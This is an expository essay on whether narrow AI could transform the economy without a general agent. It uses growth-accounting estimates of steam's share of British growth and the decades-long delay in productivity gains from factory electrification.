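# Can AI Transform the Economy Without a General Agent? Lessons from Steam, Electricity and Computing

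## What counts as transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, and what is a general agent?

A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Each did a limited kind of work. Steam engines turned heat into motion, electric motors put power where workshops wanted it, and computers did arithmetic and kept records, while people ran the firms and decided what to make. Over two centuries, these and many other technologies helped raise output per person far above any earlier level.

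Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many people who expect such a change think it will come from a general agent, a single AI system that can do nearly any cognitive work and pursue goals with little direction. The history of steam and electricity suggests that a general agent may be unnecessary. Narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one task or a small family of tasks, might spread through offices, factories and laboratories as the electric motor did, and many limited gains might add up to a very large one. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the total could be large enough, partly because of the evidence and partly because people use "transformative" and "general" in several senses.

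### Karnofsky's definition

The phrase "transformative AI" owes much of its currency to a grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it was preparing to fund work on the risks of advanced AI, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, set out what kind of AI it had in mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition on a par with the agricultural or industrial revolution, or an even more significant one. He called this rough, and added a more detailed definition that AI can satisfy in any one of three ways:

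- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology becomes the main driver of a transition of this size.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at a cost close to that of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

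The rough definition concerns an effect on the world, whereas the detailed one's conditions about scientists and jobs concern, at least in part, what AI systems can do. A set of systems could meet the jobs condition on the day of its release, before any employer had bought it. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He added the detailed definition because the rough one leaves so much to judgement, and he thought it made clearer which developments would count.

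Karnofsky meant his term to be looser than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can). He left room for systems that outperform people in only a few domains, such as AI that speeds up particular, very important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. Yet his condition about scientists requires AI that could do *all* of a scientist's work unaided. A narrow tool that made biologists ten times as productive, while they still chose the questions and ran the laboratory, would fail that condition as written but could still satisfy the rough definition. Karnofsky included the word "unaided" to mark a clear difference from the AI of 2016, and he remarked that human scientists working alongside such systems might make even faster progress. The rough definition is therefore more useful for assessing narrow AI.

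### Three levels, with electricity in the middle

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to make it more precise by sorting technologies according to the change they bring. It starts with "practically irreversible" change, which no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Nuclear weapons and electricity both brought such change, but electricity's was broader because it affected more areas of life. Changes also differ in how extreme they are for their time.

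They use these ingredients to define three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change a single domain such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, in their usage, could change most important aspects of life, and a key sign of it would be a widespread rise in economic productivity. They compare this level to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Radically transformative AI would shift the measures people use to track human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

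Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the *radical* level, not the lower level called "transformative". Electricity, to which enthusiasts often compare AI, is one level below the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it there because electricity and the combustion engine, despite their wide effects, did not by themselves change the nature of civilisation as farming did, and do not appear to have changed measures of well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. If they are right, AI could have as much effect as electricity and still not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

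*The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* treats the second and third industrial revolutions as real because, like the first, they changed technology, the labour process, workplace relations, communities and the world economy. These criteria concern the kind of change, whereas Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone look at its size on long-run charts.

Comparing one technology with an entire revolution is also somewhat lopsided, because any single technology will look small beside a cluster of them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that no single technology is an agreed analogue for their radical level, since historians dispute the steam engine's contribution and the great changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they name steam and the domestication of plants as the critical technologies that, at least initially, drove the industrial and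 agricultural revolutions. They suggest that AI may already be more like a cluster, a common method behind language processing, computer vision and robotics. They think the radical level is plausible, though speculative, once AI can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, whether through one human-level system or many separate services.

### What "comparable" could mean

A change could be comparable to the industrial revolution in how fast the economy grows each year, in the level of income and welfare people eventually reach, or in whether it permanently breaks the earlier trend. Writers on AI switch between these meanings, and much of what they can conclude depends on which one they use.

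The longest record for testing them comes from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It charts six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people outside extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for technological power) and the share of people living in democracies. All six stay nearly flat for millennia and turn upwards shortly after 1800. Global life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, then rose by about 36. Muehlhauser used estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong that put world output per person between about 90 and 200 dollars (at 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, then at 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000.

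Growth rates calculated from DeLong's figures show how far the readings diverge. World output per person grew by a little over 0.8 per cent a year between 1800 and 1850, which is slow by today's standards, then by about 1.6 per cent a year in the next half-century and 2.3 per cent in the twentieth century. Mainstream forecasts collected in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* put AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, which is more than the whole of growth in world output per person between 1800 and 1850. Ordinary forecasts for AI therefore imply a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution if the change is measured in percentage points.

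The same test is extremely hard to meet when growth is measured as a multiple of its earlier rate. Even if output per person had climbed from the bottom of DeLong's pre-industrial range to the top within a single millennium, it would have grown by only 0.08 per cent a year, so growth after 1800 was at least ten times as fast. Growth at ten times the rate of today's rich economies would be extraordinary. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds its highest previous level by more than 30 per cent. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, and explosive growth would require nearly that much in one year. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor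 productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) to at least three to five times its historical average.

Judging transformation by the eventual level of output requires a comparison with the level the economy would have reached without AI. Output per person in 2000 was more than thirty times what it had been in 1800, but two more centuries at the twentieth century's growth rate would multiply it about ninety-fold with no acceleration. If growth would otherwise have faded, a technology that merely kept it at 2 per cent could greatly raise the eventual level without ever producing a year of unusually fast growth.

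A lasting break in trend is the reading closest to what Muehlhauser's charts show. Suppose AI raised growth in output per person from 2 to 4 per cent a year and held it there for a century. Incomes would multiply about fifty-fold instead of seven-fold. That is a clear break in trend and a seven-fold gain in the final level, but growth would only have doubled, far short of a tenfold rise. The case might just meet the threshold of Brynjolfsson and his co-authors. If total factor productivity had been growing at 1 per cent and supplied the whole increase, its growth would triple to 3 per cent. Whether this future matches the industrial revolution therefore depends on the reading. Growth of 30 per cent a year would be very strong evidence of transformation, but growth during the industrial revolution was far lower.

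The readings also differ on timing. Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830, while Muehlhauser places the bend in many global measures between about 1800 and 1880. Open Philanthropy suggested that the eventual transformation may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of its effect on the world came later. Growth figures in 1810 would have shown little sign of it. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab restates Karnofsky's definition but also requires the transition to take much less time than the earlier revolutions, which excludes a transformation as slow as the one steam brought.

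Income can also rise without a matching gain in welfare. A blog essay from LSE (2022) points out that better material living standards in early industrial England did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours. Farming is a starker case. Karnofsky himself guesses, on his blog Cold Takes, that the quality of life fell noticeably when agriculture arrived. The agricultural revolution, one of the two benchmarks, may therefore have left the average person worse off for a very long time.

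Muehlhauser's charts leave out happiness and social life because he found no usable long-run data on them. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West, and his source on democracy begins in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. He assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bend, and says that this is "quite plausibly wrong", so the charts are much better evidence of the size of the change than of its cause.

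### Generality and agency

The "general" in "general-purpose technology" describes how widely people use a technology, while the "general" in "general agent" describes the range of things that one system can do. An electric motor only turns a shaft, yet nearly every industry uses it. Narrow AI could follow the same pattern, since a system that only reads documents might be useful in every office in the world.

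*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, gives the fullest account of the economic term and lists six characteristics. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as computers do with the chips they help to design. It makes many later inventions possible, some of which reshape the economy and often society and politics as well. It has uses across much or all of the economy, and it starts out crude. It also has no close substitute, so the felt-tip pen doesn't qualify despite its many uses, because other pens will do.

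Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave productivity out of their definition of a general-purpose technology, so a technology can qualify without raising productivity. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology would therefore not show that it is transformative. Scholars also disagree about how many technologies qualify. Some count only two or three since the industrial revolution, while the list in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering. The researcher Ben Garfinkel reserves the term "revolutionary technologies" for the few, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine, that supported an especially fundamental change in how people produce things.

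Individual AI systems differ in two separate ways: how many kinds of work they can do, and how far they pursue a goal through many steps with little direction. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Responds to a request, then stops | Pursues a goal with little direction |
|---|---|---|
| **One task or a small family of tasks** | A program that predicts the shape of a protein | A drone swarm that finds and attacks targets |
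| **Most kinds of cognitive work** | A language-model assistant that answers questions on almost any subject | A general agent, such as one system that could run a company's research, accounts and sales towards an aim its owners set once |

Both dimensions are matters of degree. Software agents that work on a programming task for hours before reporting back fall somewhere between the two lower cells.

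An AI service delivers a bounded result on request and does not pursue goals of its own between requests, so it belongs in the left-hand column. Narrow AI belongs in the upper row. The two categories overlap, but the language-model assistant is a service that is hardly narrow, and the drone swarm is narrow but not a service. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that many services together could do what people expect of a general agent.

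Steam engines and electric motors spread only as fast as people chose to adopt them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues that adoption would not set the pace of change for a powerful general agent, because that pace would depend on the agent's own aims and abilities. Narrow AI systems and services still spread as earlier technologies did, through firms deciding what to buy and how to use it.

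### Effect and ability

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and a general agent by its abilities. Experts often treat the two as the same. For example, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens with the prospect of the most consequential economic change since the industrial revolution and explains it by the possible arrival of AI that matches people in virtually every cognitive domain. They may be right that such AI would cause this change, but that is a causal claim and does not follow from the definitions.

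In a scenario based on Karnofsky's examples, one AI system reads the scientific literature and suggests hypotheses, another designs experiments and a third controls laboratory equipment. Each does only its own job, and people decide what to study and what to build. If the research yielded very cheap energy and economic growth rose permanently, AI would have transformed the economy without a general agent.

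A general agent could also exist without transforming the economy. A laboratory might build a system that can do any office job and pursue a goal for months, but if each hour of its work cost more than a skilled person's wage, firms might use it only for a few special problems and total output would barely move. Karnofsky's requirement that AI do the world's jobs at roughly human cost excludes such a system. Even an affordable system might have little effect if a government forbade most uses or if output depended on physical work the system could not do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that some people may doubt whether even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution by itself.

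A general agent that starts out expensive may well not stay that way for long, because it could work on making itself cheaper. That depends on how quickly research effort lowers costs, and on whether the agent can do the research without waiting for other people to build new chips and power stations.

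## How much of the industrial revolution was due to the steam engine?

According to the best-known estimates by economic historians, steam accounts for about a quarter of the growth in British output per worker between 1760 and 1910, and for very little of it before 1830. These estimates cover stationary engines, railways and steamships. They suggest that steam did not supply most of Britain's growth, although many people think of it as the cause of the industrial revolution. If it did supply most of the growth, then one narrow technology can be enough to transform an economy.

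### How growth accounting works

Those figures come from growth accounting, a way of splitting measured growth into its sources. It starts from a simple picture of production. Output (Y) depends on the stock of buildings and machines (K), on the amount of labour (L), and on how productively people combine them (A, total factor productivity). The usual form is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

The exponent a describes how strongly output responds to capital. If a is 0.4, then 10 per cent more capital raises output by about 4 per cent. Nobody can observe a directly, so economists use capital's share of national income instead. Their reasoning is that under competition a machine or a worker earns roughly what it, or he or she, adds to output, so the share of income going to the owners of capital indicates how much capital contributes. Written as growth rates, the equation becomes

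ΔY/Y = a(ΔK/K) + (1 − a)(ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

Economists can estimate the growth of output, capital and labour. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth not explained by capital and labour, so it includes better techniques and organisation, as well as any errors in the other estimates.

British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. Capital grew by about 2.25 per cent a year and, with a weight of 0.4, contributed 0.9 percentage points. The labour force grew by about 1.25 per cent a year and, with a weight of 0.6, contributed 0.75 points. The remaining 0.75 points are growth in total factor productivity. Output per worker grew by 1.15 per cent a year (2.4 − 1.25). Capital per worker grew by 1 per cent a year, so capital deepening contributed 0.4 points of the growth in output per worker and total factor productivity contributed 0.75.

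The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied these accounts to the whole period. The figures are in per cent a year, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Period | Due to capital | Due to labour | Total factor productivity | GDP growth | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
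| 1780–1831 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| 1831–73 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 1873–99 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 1899–1913 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.48 |

There was little growth in output per worker to explain in the decades of the famous inventions. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) uses newer output data and hours worked, and estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.19 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830. Economists once believed growth was faster. Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimate for the same period was 1.3 per cent a year, but it relied on output figures that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had adjusted with an unsuitable price index.

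### Steam's share

To isolate one technology, economists separate its equipment and its own productivity gains from everybody else's:

growth of output per worker = b × (growth of steam capital per worker) + c × (growth of total factor productivity in steam) + everything else

Here b is the share of national income that steam equipment earned, and c is the value of steam power relative to GDP. Both were small, which limited what even rapid improvement could add.

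Crafts applied this method to stationary engines in 1870–1910. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and the engines earned about 2.2 per cent of national income, so capital deepening contributed 0.09 percentage points a year. He based the productivity contribution on the fall in the annual cost of steam power to its users, from £7.9 per horsepower in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower at the end of the period, so a saving of £3.9 on each came to £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year, which brings the total contribution of stationary engines to 0.14 points a year.

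Economists call the £37.67 million a social saving, meaning the extra resources that the same output would have needed with the older technology. In one respect, this figure overstates the loss from having only the engines of 1870, because at £7.9 a horsepower firms would have bought far less than 9.659 million horsepower.

Crafts made similar calculations for railways and steamships. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), the working paper that preceded the article, counted only engines and railways. People still quote its totals, so the table gives the totals from both papers. The figures are percentage points of growth in output per worker per year.

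| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Engines and railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam engines and railways together raised British output per worker by about 23 per cent between 1760 and 1910, and steamships bring the total to about 29 per cent. Output per worker rose to about 2.8 times its 1760 level over that period, so steam accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth rate. Its contribution was largest in 1850–70, when it supplied about a third of the growth in output per worker. Its share of the growth in output per hour was nearer a fifth, because the working week was getting shorter and output per hour therefore grew faster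 than output per worker, at 2.06 per cent a year in 1856–73.

Steam contributed little to Britain's growth before 1830. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that GDP per worker rose 64 per cent between 1770 and 1860. Steam's contributions over those ninety years add up to about 9 per cent, nearly all of it after 1830. Nick von Tunzelmann had earlier calculated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

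Even the quarter may be too high. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that the equipment should not count. Without railways, investors would have earned a normal return by investing in something else, so only the productivity gain should be credited to the invention. On that view, steam added about 12 per cent to British output per worker over the whole period. Crafts (2002) suggested in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that many economists would want an answer between counting the equipment fully and leaving it out, because investment on the scale of the railways would probably have pushed down returns elsewhere.

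Steam does not explain the later slowdown in British growth either. Growth in output per hour slowed sharply after 1873, to 1.18 per cent a year, but steam was still spreading. Its contribution to growth in output per worker within industry, through capital deepening alone, rose from 0.18 percentage points a year in 1830–70 to 0.39 in 1870–1910. Some economists have blamed the slowdown on a pause between the ages of steam and electricity, but Crafts and Mills also reject the end of the steam age as the explanation.

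### Why steam took so long

Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not make a large difference to British productivity until about eighty years later. For most of that time, water wheels were a good alternative. They supplied 70,000 horsepower in Britain in 1760, against 5,000 from steam, and steam only caught up in 1830, when each supplied about 165,000. Steam engines made up around 1.5 per cent of the capital stock that year. By 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much power as water, but almost half of it was in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services hardly used it.

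Price was a large part of the reason. The annual cost of a horsepower of steam in a Lancashire cotton mill was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Early engines used low-pressure steam and burned a lot of coal. Thomas Newcomen's engines, which came before Watt's, needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's needed 12.5 pounds, mid-century high-pressure engines about 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century about 2.

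Engineers in Cornwall were building high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, because coal was very expensive there and the tin mines needed power. Lancashire mills had cheap coal and needed reliable engines, so the Cornish design was not worthwhile for them until after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850, and engineers then put much more effort into high-pressure engines.

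Steam was harder to adopt for ships because they had to carry their own coal, which took up cargo space. Early steamships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. In 1870 steamships were profitable only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. They could not profitably sail from Britain to the Far East until the 1890s, by which time they had better engines and cheap steel hulls. Steamships had crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, half a century before they took over the long routes.

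### How far to trust the estimates

The formula leaves out spillovers, the gains a technology brings to other firms that don't pay for them. The evidence for the most obvious spillovers from steam before 1850 is weak. Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals before railways could influence where people built factories. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had designed all the major new textile machines for other kinds of power, which weakens the idea that steam made them possible.

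After 1850 the omission is more serious. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argue that the Corliss engine, which had better valves and gave smooth, continuous power, helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster in cities, where firms gain from being near one another. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Steamships also lowered the cost of trade, which let countries specialise. The table includes the savings from cheaper shipping but not the gains from specialisation.

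The accounts limit how large these effects could have been. Economy-wide total factor productivity grew by about 0.75 per cent a year in the mid-nineteenth century, and steam's own productivity gains supplied 0.21 points of that in 1850–70. At most 0.54 points remain for spillovers from steam and for every other improvement in farming, iron, textiles, finance and management. If a quarter of the remainder came from steam, steam's share of growth in output per worker would rise from about a third to nearly half. If all of it did, the share would exceed four-fifths, but every other productivity improvement in Britain would then have had to depend on steam. Steam could therefore have played a leading part after 1850, though the accounts give no evidence that it did. They rule out a leading part before 1830, when most industries barely used steam.

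Other scholars reject the whole gradualist picture. In 1992 the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued that the national figures miss much of what changed. Crafts and his fellow gradualist Knick Harley had little data on glass, pottery, chemicals and metalworking, many small workshops left no records, and Crafts assumed that services grew no faster than industry. Berg and Hudson also pointed to changes that growth rates capture poorly, such as the employment of women and children in new kinds of work and the specialisation of whole regions. A few years later Peter Temin added evidence from trade. He argued that if technical progress had touched only cotton and iron, Britain should have imported its other manufactures, but it exported pottery, silverware, soap and stationery. Harley and Crafts replied with a trade model in which a country with a fast-growing population and limited farmland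 exports many kinds of manufactures to pay for its food, even when progress is narrow.

The gradualists also have a partly independent check on their estimates. Growth in total factor productivity makes it possible to pay workers, owners of capital and landlords more all at once, so it can be estimated from wages, profits and rents instead of from output. Using this method, Crafts obtained growth of 0.35 per cent a year for 1770–1800, 0.54 for 1800–30 and 0.83 for 1830–60, which is slightly higher than the output method gives but shows the same gradual rise. These estimates depend on wage data that are in dispute. Two rival series show real earnings rising by 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, much more than the series he accepts, and faster wage growth would imply faster productivity growth.

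If Berg, Hudson and Temin are right that the economy advanced faster and more widely than the accounts suggest, steam's share of the total progress would probably be smaller. Most of the additional progress would have taken place in trades that used few engines.

Slow growth can also understate what an economy has achieved. Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, while the pre-industrial economy could support growth of less than 0.5 per cent without wages falling. Based on the earlier relationship between population and pay, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter, but they rose by about 12 per cent. Growth accounting compares an economy with its own past, but it is more revealing here to compare Britain with the poorer country it would probably have become.

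### What else made the revolution

If steam was a minor cause of productivity growth before 1830, most of that growth must have come from something else. Crafts grouped the industries that modernised early: cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways. Between 1780 and 1860 output per worker grew by 0.78 per cent a year, and these industries contributed 0.46 points of it. Steam contributed about 0.11 points a year on average over the same period, much of it already counted in the group's total through railways and mills. The group's contribution is about as large as the increase in the growth rate of output per worker after 1780. Growth sped up because of a cluster of inventions, many of which first ran on water power.

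To explain why the new machines appeared when and where they did, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that people invented them in Britain because it was profitable there. British wages were high, capital was cheap, and coal made energy very cheap, so a machine that saved labour and burned fuel was worth the cost of developing. His main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. He estimates that buying one in the 1770s returned 38 per cent a year in England, 2.5 per cent in France and minus 5.2 per cent in India.

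Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, finds the high-wage explanation for the spinning jenny appealing but not yet convincing. At English prices, the jenny would have been profitable even with low French wages, and it would have been very profitable in Philadelphia. English wages were already high enough to make it profitable in 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves built one. Incentives may explain why the British adopted such machines so quickly, but they are less good at explaining when the machines were invented.

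Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, emphasises knowledge. He argues that natural philosophers, engineers and craftsmen in eighteenth-century Britain came to share a programme of experimenting on practical problems and publishing the results, and that the same Enlightenment thinking gradually improved laws and institutions. Progress from a single great invention stalls unless many people keep improving it, and on this account Britain had those people. The patent record offers some support. Half of the most important patents granted between 1702 and 1841 dated from before 1795, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823, which fits a pattern of breakthroughs followed by many small improvements. Crafts objects that it is hard to connect anonymous workshop improvements with scientific societies, and that many of the better laws came late. Parliament did not reform the expensive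 patent system until 1852.

High wages could have given people a reason to invent, and shared knowledge could have given them the means, so Allen and Mokyr may both be right. Luck probably mattered too. Even in a country with favourable conditions, the chance of a breakthrough in cotton spinning was small in any one year, and nobody could have predicted the decade in which it would happen. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, still describes the cause of the acceleration as controversial.

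### What this means for AI

Britain industrialised through many technologies that each did a narrow job, such as spinning machines, iron furnaces, canals, steam engines and locomotives, and no single one accounted for most of the change. So the lack of a general agent is not in itself a reason to think AI can't transform the economy. But improvements had to spread across many industries to have a large effect on national growth. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers, and national growth stayed modest while most other trades worked much as before. Narrow AI systems confined to programming and customer service could likewise transform those fields but have only a small effect on the whole economy.

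If AI raised growth in output per worker by 0.41 points a year, steam's best rate, for twenty years, output per worker would end up about 8.5 per cent higher than it otherwise would. That would be useful, but far from an industrial revolution on any of the readings of "comparable". The mainstream forecasts that Anthropic collected, at about 1.5 points a year, are more than three times steam's best rate. Computers and communications equipment also beat that rate, adding 0.68 points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90. To match Britain's whole transformation, AI would have to do as much as steam, textile machines, ironworks and a century of small improvements did together, or lead to inventions that economists would later credit to other industries.

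## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but American factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Businesses began buying computers in the 1950s, yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Besides the machines, firms needed redesigned equipment, new buildings, trained staff and different ways of organising work, which took longer to produce than the motors and computers. Both technologies also began as a very small part of the economy, so even rapid progress in them added little to national output.

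### Why each side waits for the other

The standard explanation for the delay comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. They divide the economy into the firms that improve a core technology, such as electric motors or computer chips, and the many industries that use it. A better core technology makes invention in the user industries more rewarding. For example, a machine-tool maker gains more from designing a new lathe when good motors are available. New lathes increase demand for motors, which makes improving motors more profitable. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call these links innovational complementarities.

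The same links can stop everyone from investing. Suppose a motor maker and a lathe maker can each spend £10 million, one on a better motor and the other on a lathe designed around it. Either project alone would bring benefits worth £8 million, but the two together would bring £30 million. Neither company will invest if it expects the other not to, because it would spend £10 million to create £8 million. Even if each trusts the other to invest, both may hold back, because customers and rivals usually keep part of the benefit. If they keep £12 million, each company gets £9 million back for its £10 million, so neither invests, although the two projects would have left society £10 million better off.

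Firms in different user industries also affect one another. A loom maker and a printing-press maker may never deal with each other, but each one's orders help pay for better motors that the other can use. Neither counts the other's benefit when deciding how much to spend. For both reasons, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect firms to invest too little and too late.

Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg later built this into a model of long-run growth in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In their model, each new generation of a general-purpose technology prompts firms to invest in things that work with it, but the economy benefits only when enough of those things exist. Output and productivity therefore grow slowly or even fall at first, and growth speeds up later.

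A stream of follow-on inventions also makes the eventual gains last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was full. After that, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than it had before the light bulb.

Narrow AI could start the same process, because the industries that use the technology develop the follow-on inventions, but productivity gains would come with the same delay.

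### How factories electrified

The delay in American factories is well documented because engineers debated electric power in their journals for forty years. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used those debates to trace the change stage by stage.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts ran from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop the whole factory, and fire could spread between floors through the holes cut for belts. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oil drippers, which the machine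 operators filled every day.

The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. A professor who visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 found electric motors in the basement, next to the engines they had replaced, turning the same shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity allowed the mill to use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor did not change. In the early 1890s, steam was usually still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power and had no such dam.

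During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups and give each group its own motor and a short shaft. The General Electric works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. Managers could switch off a department that had no work, and a typical factory used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. Energy for driving machinery was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so this saving lowered the total cost by less than 1 per cent. It mattered more that manufacturers could design their buildings more freely. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with its shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with shafts and belts.

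In the last stage, known as unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. Every motor had to be strong enough for the heaviest work its machine might do, so a factory could need five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Unit drive saved some energy and maintenance, but driving machinery probably accounted for only about a twentieth of production costs.

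The large gains came from changes managers could make once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and move one machine without disturbing the others. Electric cranes could travel over the whole floor. Workers could take portable tools to a heavy piece of metal instead of hauling the metal to the tools. Belts no longer blocked the light, and machines ran at a steadier speed. F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

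Some of these witnesses sold electrical equipment, and satisfied customers were more likely to give talks about their factories than disappointed ones. Their reports are good evidence of how motors helped, but not of how much. The table compares the spread of electric motors in American manufacturing with two measures of productivity that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
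|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by only about 1.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919, while electric motors went from supplying almost none of factories' driving power to more than half. Output per hour then grew by about 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half in the same decade. Factories no longer needed heavy shafting or buildings strong enough to hold it up, and materials passed through them faster.

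### Why the change took forty years

Electricity was scarce and expensive at first. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, notes that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899. In 1909 factories generated 64 per cent of the electricity their motors used. Power companies then installed steam turbines, which were cheaper and more efficient in large sizes, and joined small networks into regional ones. By 1919 factories bought 57 per cent of the electricity for their motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say that electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when the price of electricity fell substantially relative to other prices. Changes in regulation also helped by freeing power companies from control by individual towns.

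Most manufacturers also already had working factories. Scrapping sound shafts, belts and buildings to save a few per cent would have been wasteful, so firms often added motors and kept the old layout. New factories adopted unit drive much more readily, and strong investment in the 1920s produced many of them. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

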